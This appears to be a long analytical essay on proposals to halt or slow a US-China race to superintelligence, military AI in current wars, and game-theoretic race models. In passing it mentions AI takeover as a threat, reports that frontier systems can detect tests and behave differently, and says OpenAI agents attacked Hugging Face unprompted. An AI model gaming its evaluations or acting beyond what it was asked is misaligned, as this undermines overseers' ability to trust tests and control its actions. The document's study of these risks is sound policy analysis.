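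*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists five dangers that even the winner of a race would face, each of which could kill 100 million people or do comparable harm. AI systems might take over, or someone might use obedient ones to seize power. A frightened rival might start a war. Rapid changes might disrupt one part of society after another until society collapsed, or people might gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they could not take them back. Making AI systems do what their makers intend would prevent only a takeover by AI. Preventing the other four also requires laws, treaties and institutions, which a race leaves less time to build.

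A rational government might still race. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence. They also see a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they don't, an outcome they consider equally bad, so they go ahead. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5 per cent would reverse their choice. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, because each side prefers restraint if it expects the other to hold back. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

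### What the proposals would forbid

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has published a complete draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training any new model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and anything smaller would need neither. The limit is severe, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models.

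The draft would also forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take a week to reach the level that requires approval and about two years to reach the banned level.

The United States and China would run the agreement through a joint council and bring in as many other countries as possible. Scher and colleagues think a pause by these two countries alone might last only a couple of years before someone else caught up. Members would therefore use sanctions to pressure countries outside the agreement and, if necessary, disrupt their projects. The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not yet exist,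 and describe a version that governments could adopt in stages.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, released a less restrictive plan called *AI 2040*. The group recommends this scenario but does not predict it. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. In the scenario the world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, despite severe limits on AI progress and robot production.

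William MacAskill proposed a much shorter pause in a January 2026 note for the research group Forethought. The United States would promise in advance to stop frontier AI development for one month at the start of an intelligence explosion, when AI begins to speed up technological progress dramatically. A panel of experts would decide when that point had come. Any country that also verifiably paused could send delegates to a convention, which would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, and the protection of democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. The United States would probably have the final say.

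| Proposal | What it would restrict | Who would take part | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | The United States and China first, then as many countries as possible | When superintelligence can be built safely, perhaps after decades |
| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | The pace of AI progress and robot production | The United States and China, with other governments | With superintelligence in 2040 |
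| Convention (Forethought) | All frontier AI development | The United States, and any country that also pauses | After one month, unless the convention extends it |

MacAskill's pause is the easiest to accept, because a month would use up only a small part of an American lead of about seven months. It would also achieve the least by itself, since its value depends on what the delegates could agree on in that time. MacAskill acknowledges that the pause would come too late if the intelligence explosion took only days or weeks. He also concedes that it would give rivals an extra month to try to steal American models, but he expects most of them to prefer taking part in the convention.

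People who work on AI could press governments and companies to slow down. In July 2026 employees in the industry published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, two months before Amodei's essay with a similar title. MacAskill suggests a stronger step, a union of computer scientists who would refuse to continue their research past the threshold unless the United States kept its promise to pause.

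### Cheating

Critics object that a halt favours whoever cheats. If the United States stopped and China secretly continued, the United States would lose its lead and China would reach superintelligence first. Katzke and Futerman reply that a government that cheated would face the same risks of war and loss of control as one that raced openly. A government that understood those risks would cheat only if it expected its rival to cheat, so even inspections that were far from perfect could deter both sides from cheating.

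This reply is convincing only if both governments fear superintelligence itself. In the earlier example, American leaders saw a 10 per cent chance of losing control, so an agreement had to reduce the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10 per cent. If they saw only a 1 per cent chance, the agreement would have to reduce the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 1 per cent, and no inspectorate could credibly promise that. Amadori and colleagues find that people who expect the winner to dominate the world and people who expect superintelligence to destroy humanity largely agree about how fast AI will advance, but disagree about whether anyone could control superintelligence. The governments most confident that their own engineers could control it are therefore the hardest to persuade to halt.

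A secret AI project could gain more under a strict halt than under a slowdown. Suppose a country hid 100,000 advanced chips. If other countries were still developing AI slowly with millions of chips, the hidden project might never catch up. If everyone else had stopped, it could take the lead. But a strict halt also makes cheating easier to recognise, because any large unmonitored collection of chips would be a violation. Inspectors could count chips without having to judge how dangerous a model was. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, find no method for judging this that experts would universally accept.

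Katzke and Futerman expect that fear of a race will make strong enforcement unnecessary. Scher and colleagues are more cautious. They provide for sanctions and sabotage because a single confident government could otherwise undo the agreement. But sabotage would bring back much of the danger of MAIM, especially if the country that cheated had nuclear weapons.

### Better algorithms

A limit on computing power becomes less useful as researchers learn to do more with the same chips. Suppose superintelligence would take 10²⁶ operations with today's methods, a hundred times the limit in the draft treaty. If better algorithms halved that requirement every year, it would fall to the limit in less than seven years. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would eventually have to restrict ordinary research and small businesses.

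Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. If the ban slowed the halving to once every four years, the same fall would take about 27 years. These numbers are invented, but they show that a treaty meant to last for decades depends more on controlling research than on counting chips. Research is much harder to control, because a few people can develop an idea on a whiteboard, and inspectors would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect it.

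Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. If so, no halt based on computing power can be permanent. A temporary halt could still be worthwhile if safety researchers and governments used the extra years well, and this is an argument for starting one while advanced AI still needs thousands of expensive chips.

### The cost of waiting

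Delay would also postpone whatever good superintelligence could do. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent half of those deaths, delaying it from 2030 to 2040 would lead to about 300 million more deaths, equal to 3.7 per cent of the 8.2 billion people alive today. If we count only people alive today, the delay would have to reduce the chance of extinction by about 3.7 percentage points to be worthwhile. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put that chance at around 10 per cent, so the delay would have to remove more than a third of the risk. If we also count future generations, a much smaller reduction would be enough.

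Amodei saw another drawback to an early pause, because safety researchers need capable systems to study. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this but reply that racing leaves less time to use each system. If a race doubled the speed of development, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaced it.

That is a good reason to prefer slow progress to fast, but it gives less support to a complete halt. Under the draft treaty, researchers could spend decades on existing models without learning how stronger ones behave. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, they would keep seeing new systems and have more time to understand each one. Scher and colleagues would accept the loss of better models because nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, and a failure might leave no chance to try again. Their halt is easier to defend if researchers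 can still learn a great deal from today's models about how to make a superintelligence safe.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. The United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might reveal secrets, and industry and investors would lose money. They also see some risk that authoritarian governments would abuse the controls, though they think an unrestricted race is more dangerous in this respect.

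### Joint safety research

If governments refuse to limit what AI can do, they could still work together on making it safe. Rendall and colleagues argue that no country has an interest in its rivals losing control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns. During the Cold War, the United States similarly gave the Soviet Union information about the code locks on American nuclear weapons. As an early step, Rendall and colleagues suggest bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety. Cooperation would help most if it gave whichever country first deploys superintelligence the knowledge to do so safely. Even without an agreement, one country could publish its safety discoveries and let others adopt them.

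Sharing safety technology is more achievable than a halt, because neither side has to give up its lead or trust inspectors. But some safety methods would also make AI more useful to an army, unlike a code lock, which does not make a weapon more powerful. Governments may therefore be more willing to share tests for dangerous behaviour than methods for correcting it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's work also suggests a limit to what research can achieve on its own. Much of that research aims to find out when a system has become too dangerous to develop further or release, but this knowledge has little value if competition prevents developers from stopping. Joint research would be more useful if the two governments also agreed in advance which test results would lead both to pause.

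## Doubting the race and putting present military uses first

Plans to halt a race to superintelligence assume that such a race exists or soon will. Some researchers think the race is mostly an American story that benefits the people who tell it and could come true if enough officials act on it. They would start by getting a more accurate picture of China and cooperating with it where possible. Other critics care more about the AI that armies already use. They argue that talk of a race and of human extinction has lowered the standards for these systems, and they would start by making armies test them properly.

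### Who promotes the story

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned that talk of a race carried risks, as did an actual race. They saw these risks as including developers cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, has since gone further. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", a line that Rendall and colleagues quote. He considers it a fiction that China is already racing for such dominance, but in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he calls it plausible that AI could one day let the leading country make its advantage permanent.

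*When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traces how technology companies have used the story of an AI race. One of the four set out much of the evidence in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer. In 2017 Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later decided this was a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Alexandr Wang, who later co-wrote the MAIM proposal, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company, Scale AI, won a $249 million Pentagon deal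 in 2022. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that a country must give up safety oversight to stay ahead. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, after supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The ban did not become law. Abiri thinks giving up oversight is a mistake even for someone who cares only about national security, because leads in AI are so short-lived. By one measure, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months.

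All this shows that the companies had a motive to exaggerate, but a company can also profit from a warning that is true. The sceptics have connections of their own. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded think tanks that helped shape the Biden administration's approach to China. (Since the article criticises that approach, the funding is not an obvious reason to distrust it.)

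The idea of a race may also matter less than its critics suppose. R. David Edelman of MIT, speaking in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, said that some people on both sides see a race, but that it does not drive most American policy. Some of the loudest advocates of winning do not have superintelligence in mind. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. That commercial contest would continue even if China were proven not to be seeking superintelligence.

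### What China appears to want

China's published plans are mostly about putting AI to use. In 2017 its State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, which alarmed American officials. But the AI+ Initiative, the fullest statement of national strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. Its priorities are spreading AI through industry, boosting the economy and coping with demographic change. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". That phrase is less dramatic in Chinese, because the term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI.

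In The Wire China in 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon and thought current methods would probably not be enough to reach it. They saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They also cited China's steps on safety, including an association launched with government support in February 2025 as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

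Chinese companies are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Alibaba's chief executive called it the company's primary objective. So far these companies have had much less money to pursue it. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

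However, low spending is weak evidence of low ambition, because American export controls limit the chips that China can buy. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for laboratories with fewer chips and less capital. China might therefore race if it could, but in 2026 Beijing held up imports of Nvidia chips that Washington had approved, which suggests otherwise. Beijing would probably have let the chips in if it expected superintelligence within two or three years. It might have kept them out to build up its own industry if it was preparing for a contest lasting decades.

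Other signs suggest a race. Abiri notes that Xi Jinping called in 2018 for China to take the high ground in core AI technologies. Amadori and colleagues cite reports that Bank of China had committed 1 trillion yuan to the AI industry and that the authorities had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. The travel advice is stronger evidence than the lending, because bank loans could support ordinary uses of AI, whereas restricting experts' travel suggests that the government sees their knowledge as a strategic asset. But Rendall and colleagues do not yet see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. The Lowy Institute describes Chinese developers as "doggedly in pursuit" of American models, and companies can try to catch up with those models without a national plan to reach superintelligence first.

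Military competition over AI is easier to establish than a race to superintelligence. In its 2019 defence white paper, China expected warfare to become more "intelligent", and the Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* called this an actual arms race that was already under way. But drones and targeting software do not require superintelligence, so a country can compete hard over them without seeking a decisive strategic advantage.

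As of late 2026, the evidence best fits the view that China wants to stay close to the frontier and profit from AI throughout its economy, but has no crash programme for superintelligence. A secret programme would not appear in public documents, and Chinese leaders could change their minds. The clearest warning would be a move to bring the country's scattered computing power under central control, which any serious state project would need. Transformer reports no concerted move to do this.

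### How the story could come true

Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold. American officials who expect a race restrict China's access to technology and announce that they intend to dominate. Chinese officials conclude that AI matters more to their security than they had thought, and spend more on it. The Americans then cite this spending as proof that they were right to expect a race. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a similar "snowball effect", in which tighter American controls push a cornered China to seek leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan.

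The story of a race can also weaken the position of people in China who want more caution. At a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, one Chinese participant said that the language about a race for global dominance at the start of the American AI Action Plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

Critics writing in Lawfare object that the word "race" implies a finish line, whereas countries keep accumulating dangerous military capabilities with no fixed end. Someone who expects AI to improve itself rapidly would answer that there is a finish line, the point at which that self-improvement begins.

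A real race could begin even if nobody exaggerated China's aims. If an American laboratory's AI were visibly improving itself, Chinese leaders would have reason to react whatever American politicians said. And if claims of a race have already changed Chinese policy, proving that they were exaggerated at first will not change it back. The sceptics' advice is therefore most useful now, while China still appears undecided. Officials can also follow it without giving up any AI project, since they need only stop exaggerating China's aims.

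### How safe is safe enough?

During the Cold War, engineers developed a way to decide how much risk a dangerous technology may impose. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, use the work of one of them, Chauncey Starr, to criticise current practice in military AI. Starr had worked on the Manhattan Project and supported using the bomb against Japan. He thought that in a democracy technical experts should estimate a risk and representatives of the public should decide whether to accept it. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, similar to the risks of everyday life.

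A limit like this determines how reliable the equipment must be. Suppose a plant has a dangerous fault once every 20 years, and each fault would kill a particular worker unless an emergency system shut the plant down. To bring that worker's risk of death down to 1 in 10,000 a year, the system must reduce it 500-fold, so it may fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed.

Engineers sort such requirements into four Safety Integrity Levels. Level 1 allows a system to fail 1 to 10 per cent of the times it is needed, and each higher level is ten times stricter. The shutdown system in the example needs level 2. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence by testing alone would take about 1,500 realistic tests without a failure. Engineers must also reduce any remaining risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

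The developer then presents a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. High scores on general tests cannot replace this argument. Aviation regulators certify each aircraft design against specific requirements, and Khlaaf and Myers West think a model that selects targets needs equally specific approval.

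They use "safety revisionism" to mean replacing these methods and terms with vaguer ones, often under the same names. For example, Google DeepMind has described basing a robustness target on a safety case, although engineers normally set the target first and use the safety case to show that a system meets it. In computer security, "red-teaming" means staging an attack to see whether an organisation can detect it and respond, but AI companies use the term for probing a model for harmful answers. A defence official who hears these terms may wrongly assume that someone has done the checks they normally refer to.

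Khlaaf and Myers West see the results in the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, whose job was to work out how to evaluate general-purpose AI models for defence. It evaluated their broad capabilities instead of applying established military safety standards, and its work led to a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". The US Navy's chief information officer did not recommend commercial models for operations, warning that they had inherent security flaws.

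They blame both the supposed arms race and speculation about existential risk. Their evidence about the arms race is stronger, since officials and companies openly cite China when they ask for faster adoption. They also quote Vice President JD Vance's remark that "hand-wringing about safety" will not win the AI future, and argue that he could say this because AI companies had separated the word "safety" from its engineering meaning. But a politician in a hurry might be just as impatient with traditional safety engineering, and many of the people most worried about extinction want slower development and more testing. Still, the link has some basis, because Amodei fears a catastrophe and has also wanted democracies to gain military superiority through AI.

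### AI in current wars

In Gaza, the Israeli army has used AI mainly to choose targets. A system called Gospel recommends buildings to attack, Lavender marks people as suspected fighters, and Where's Daddy signals when a marked person arrives home. General-purpose models help transcribe and translate intercepted conversations, although they are less accurate in Arabic than in English. Another program estimates how many civilians are near a target by counting mobile phones, so it misses children without phones and anyone whose battery has run out. Khlaaf and Myers West say these systems contributed to the heavy civilian death toll. The Israeli military says the systems assist analysts, who make the decisions.

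In Ukraine, some small drones use AI to keep steering towards a target after jamming has cut the link to the pilot. Jamming would otherwise protect the target, so both armies have a strong reason to let software control the last seconds of an attack.

Errors accumulate when one program uses another's output. Suppose software is right 95 per cent of the time when transcribing a call and when translating it, and 90 per cent of the time when identifying the person and when estimating how many civilians are nearby. If the errors are independent, all four steps are right in only 73 per cent of cases. An officer who approves the final recommendation may see a name and an address but not an earlier error, such as a mistranslated word.

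Defenders of these systems may reply that people make mistakes too. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as the standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That goes too far, since a commander choosing between two methods needs to know which would kill fewer civilians. But the comparison has to include the number of attacks. An analyst who picks 10 targets a day and is wrong about 5 per cent of them makes one mistake every two days, while software that picks 200 and is wrong about 2 per cent makes four mistakes a day.

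### Shared causes and remedies

Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* makes the moral case for starting with present harms, because people are suffering now while superintelligence remains theoretical. Khlaaf and Myers West call the dangers of military AI existential. They are right that military AI systems can destroy whole families, but the systems do not threaten humanity's survival. For someone ranking existential risks, these systems matter mainly because they could help start or worsen a great-power war, and because armies may carry careless habits over to more powerful AI.

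Those habits are the best reason to work on present and extreme risks together. A ministry that skips tests on targeting software because it fears falling behind China will probably do the same with a far more capable system. Independent testing, public reporting of accidents and limits set by legislatures would help in both cases. Better testing can also appeal to armies that care about neither kind of risk because, as Khlaaf and Myers West point out, an enemy could tamper with the commercial models and data that military systems rely on.

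But some remedies help with only one of the two. A cap on the computing power used for training would do little about targeting software, which can be dangerous even when it is far from the frontier. Negotiations on autonomous weapons may preserve human control over attacks without making a laboratory's most advanced model any safer. Traditional safety engineering also has limits. Rendall and colleagues report that frontier AI systems can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently as a result, so 1,500 clean tests might prove very little. In 2025 Khlaaf and Myers West called it speculative to ascribe autonomy to such models. That view is harder to defend now that OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face without being asked to.

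Doubts that China is racing to AGI do not make superintelligence less dangerous either. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think the race is between American companies. If they are right, the United States could slow it through its own laws, without waiting for a treaty with China.

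## Does competition reduce safety? The formal models

The case for a halt and the case for a lead both depend on how a race would affect safety, whether or not China is racing yet. Game theorists have tried to work out when competition makes developers careless. They specify what the racers want and what they can do, then calculate what they would choose.

The formal models are solved for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices such that no player could do better by changing only its own. An equilibrium can be terrible for everybody. If every developer cuts corners because the others do, none gains by being careful alone, although all would be safer if they stopped together.

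### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that several later papers extend or dispute. Teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

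A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with a gap of 0.2 between them and an enmity of 0.8. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the other team could overtake it by dropping just below 0.3. That would give the laggard a 30 per cent chance of success, worth 0.3 to it, whereas letting the leader win is worth only 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The laggard would therefore cut corners, and the leader would have to respond. This stops when the leader reaches 0.25. The laggard would then have to drop to 0.05 to win, which is worth 0.05, and letting the leader win is worth 0.25 × 0.2, which is also 0.05. In general,

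leader's safety level = capability gap ÷ enmity,

up to a maximum of 1. In the example this is 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, so the race ends in disaster three times out of four. The table shows how the chance of disaster changes with each number.

| Capability gap | Enmity 0.4 | Enmity 0.8 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75% | 87.5% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 75% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 50% | 60% |

A larger lead makes the leader safer, but a policy that widens the lead may also make the rival more hostile. If export controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.5 to 0.375.

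### Why more information can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know less. In one case each team knows only its own capability, and in another no team knows even that. The second sounds strange, but they thought it close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. (It is less true now that developers can run one another's released models through the same tests.) With two teams, the equilibrium safety levels, again up to a maximum of 1, are

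nobody knows any capability: μ ÷ 2e
each team knows only its own capability, x: x ÷ (1 + e)
everybody knows everything: gap ÷ e.

The total chance of disaster is an average over all the capabilities the teams might have. The table uses an enmity of 0.8. A high μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

| Maximum capability, μ | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everybody knows |
|---|---|---|---|
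| 0.5 | 69% | 81% | 79% |
| 1 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
| 2 | 0% | 27% | 35% |
| 4 | 0% | 7% | 19% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's, because a team then cannot tell whether cutting a corner would win the race or just make its own victory more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak. But a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too, which becomes unlikely as the range of possible capabilities, μ, widens. When teams know each other's capabilities as well as their own, two strong teams will also take large risks if they are closely matched. Doubling μ from 2 to 4 reduces the danger from two weak teams by three-quarters, but reduces the danger from two closely matched teams by only about half.

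This is a weak argument for secrecy as a policy. At low values of μ, full openness is slightly safer than letting each team know only about itself, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can hinder the trust needed for an agreement. Trust is one way to lower enmity, and lower enmity reduces the danger in every row of the table.

Adding teams also raises the chance of disaster, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With μ at 1 and all teams knowing each other's capabilities, going from two teams to five raises the chance from 59 to 79 per cent. With μ at 8 and each team knowing only its own capability, the same change lowers it from 1.7 to 0.7 per cent, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

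### Luck, and accidents by the loser

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their version, the chance that the state with the better score wins is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead in score)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1, 77 per cent if m is 6, and 98 per cent if m is 20.

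More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to help a state win. The role of luck also affects whether full information is more dangerous than private information. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with high enmity, full information is more dangerous only when decisiveness, m, is above about 6, and is safer below that. Two states that know they are equally capable cut corners because a tiny improvement could decide the race. As luck comes to matter more, such an improvement helps less, and both states quickly become more careful. A state that knows only its own capability expects its rival to be some distance ahead or behind, so a little more luck does not change its decision much.

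They suggest that decisiveness rises as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could say how much an extra laboratory would help, but the estimates later narrowed. If AI follows the same course, telling rivals how capable they are may make a race safer in its early years and more dangerous near the end.

In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. A further extension also counts the risk from the losing state, which may run dangerous tests during the race. If the two states contribute equally to the total risk, a state that lowers its own safety level by 10 points lowers overall safety by only 5 but still gets all of the extra speed. Each state therefore has less reason to be careful, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous whatever the states know about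 each other. This matters for AI because a laboratory in second place could also lose control of a system.

### When safety research backfires

Making a technology safer can encourage people to use a more dangerous version of it. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe examine this effect in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In each period of their model, two states choose whether to wait, deploy a version of the technology they understand well, or deploy the most powerful version they can build. The most powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but is also more likely to cause a disaster.

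A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect. A government can deploy a cautious version of a weapon, with a 5 per cent chance of disaster and a 50 per cent chance that its rival wins, or a powerful version, with a 25 per cent chance of disaster and a 10 per cent chance that its rival wins. A disaster reduces the government's payoff by 1, and losing reduces it by e. Researchers then reduce the powerful version's chance of disaster to 15 per cent.

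| Enmity | Cost of the cautious version | Cost of the powerful version, before and after the research | Chance of disaster, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.28, then 0.18 | 5%, then 15% |
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.31, then 0.21 | 25%, then 15% |

With low enmity, the research leads the government to switch to the powerful version, and the chance of disaster triples. With high enmity, the government was already using the powerful version, so the research makes it safer. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also find in their fuller model that safety research is more likely to help between bitter rivals than between mild ones. It always helps once the powerful version is safe enough, which in the example means a risk below 5 per cent.

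This complicates the case for joint safety research but doesn't defeat it, because an agreement to pause when tests show too much risk would prevent the switch and keep the benefit of the research.

The earlier result that a bigger gap is safer does not always hold in this model. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard gambles on a risky version because it has no other way to win. If the laggard catches up, it can compete without gambling, and the risk to both states falls. A leader may therefore be safer far ahead of its rival, or level with it, than slightly ahead.

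A related model, *The IAEA Solution*, examines a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can be self-enforcing because both sides benefit from keeping it. When the rewards for coming first are high, however, it prevents a race only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard. A laggard close behind the leader, for example, probably has too good a chance of winning to accept the bargain.

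### The prisoner's dilemma between states

Critics of a halt often say that AI puts states in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of RAND tested this claim in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). According to Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), they found that states are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma when the risk from misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of moving first.

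Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 60 to each country, and that a country that races alone gains 30 while its rival loses 30. If either country races, both also face an expected loss from accidents.

| What the countries do | Accident cost of 10 | Accident cost of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one races | 80 for the racer, 20 for the other | 50 for the racer, −10 for the other |
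| Both race | 50 each | 20 each |

With an accident cost of 10, this is a prisoner's dilemma. By racing, a country gets 80 instead of 60 if its rival holds back, and 50 instead of 20 if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 50, although both would get 60 if they held back. With an accident cost of 40, a country still races if it expects its rival to race (20 is better than −10), but holds back if it expects its rival to hold back (60 is better than 50). Mutual restraint is then also a Nash equilibrium, and the problem becomes one of trust, as Katzke and Futerman argued. This happens once the accident cost exceeds 30, which is what a country gains by racing alone before subtracting that cost.

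In a prisoner's dilemma, a treaty must punish cheating severely enough to outweigh the gain, while in a trust dilemma it only has to convince each government that the other is complying.

### Does a worse disaster deter anyone?

The RAND model suggests that governments will hold back if they think the danger is great enough. Tan's paper, subtitled "The Suicide Region and the Race to Artificial General Intelligence", denies this. The first country to deploy AGI gains a prize worth V if the system is safe, which has probability π. If it isn't, both countries suffer damage D. Deployment costs I, and the loser gets a share S of the prize. The two payoffs are

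deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
letting the rival deploy: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected damage, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines and cancels out when a country compares them. It therefore deploys when

V > I ÷ [(1 − 2S)π].

The size of the disaster is not in this condition. A government considering a nuclear first strike faces a different one. If it waits and deterrence holds, it survives and loses nothing, so it strikes only when

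V > [I + (1 − π)D] ÷ π,

where π is now the chance that the strike disarms the enemy. Here a worse disaster makes an attack less attractive. The table compares the two, assuming that the chance of success is 80 per cent, that the cost is 10 and that the winner takes everything.

| Damage from a disaster | Prize needed to deploy AGI | Prize needed to launch a nuclear first strike |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
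| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 |

If the prize is worth 25 and the damage is 100, a country expects to lose 10 by deploying AGI. It deploys anyway, because it expects to lose 20 if its rival deploys first. Tan calls the range in which this happens the suicide region, and it grows as the possible disaster gets worse.

Roussel and colleagues come to nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model each country either races, which carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, which carries none. Racing against a country that has paused makes victory more likely. They value a safe win at 1, a safe loss at 1 − W (where W is the winner's advantage), and a catastrophe at −C. If its rival pauses, a country does best to pause as well when

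C > (W × L ÷ 0.15) × [1 − exp(−0.15 ÷ σ)] − 1,

where L is its chance of losing if both pause and σ measures uncertainty about how to build superintelligence. For two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all race, with σ at 0.1, the threshold is about 1.6. The calculation is easy to check. If both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. Racing alone raises a country's chance of winning to 82 per cent, but with C at 1.6 each win is worth only 0.85 − 0.15 × 1.6 = 0.61, so racing is also worth about 0.5.

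A country that expects its rival to race needs a much stronger reason to pause. The table gives both thresholds for evenly matched countries.

| Conditions | Pausing is best if the rival pauses, when C exceeds | Pausing is best even if the rival races, when C exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage of 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

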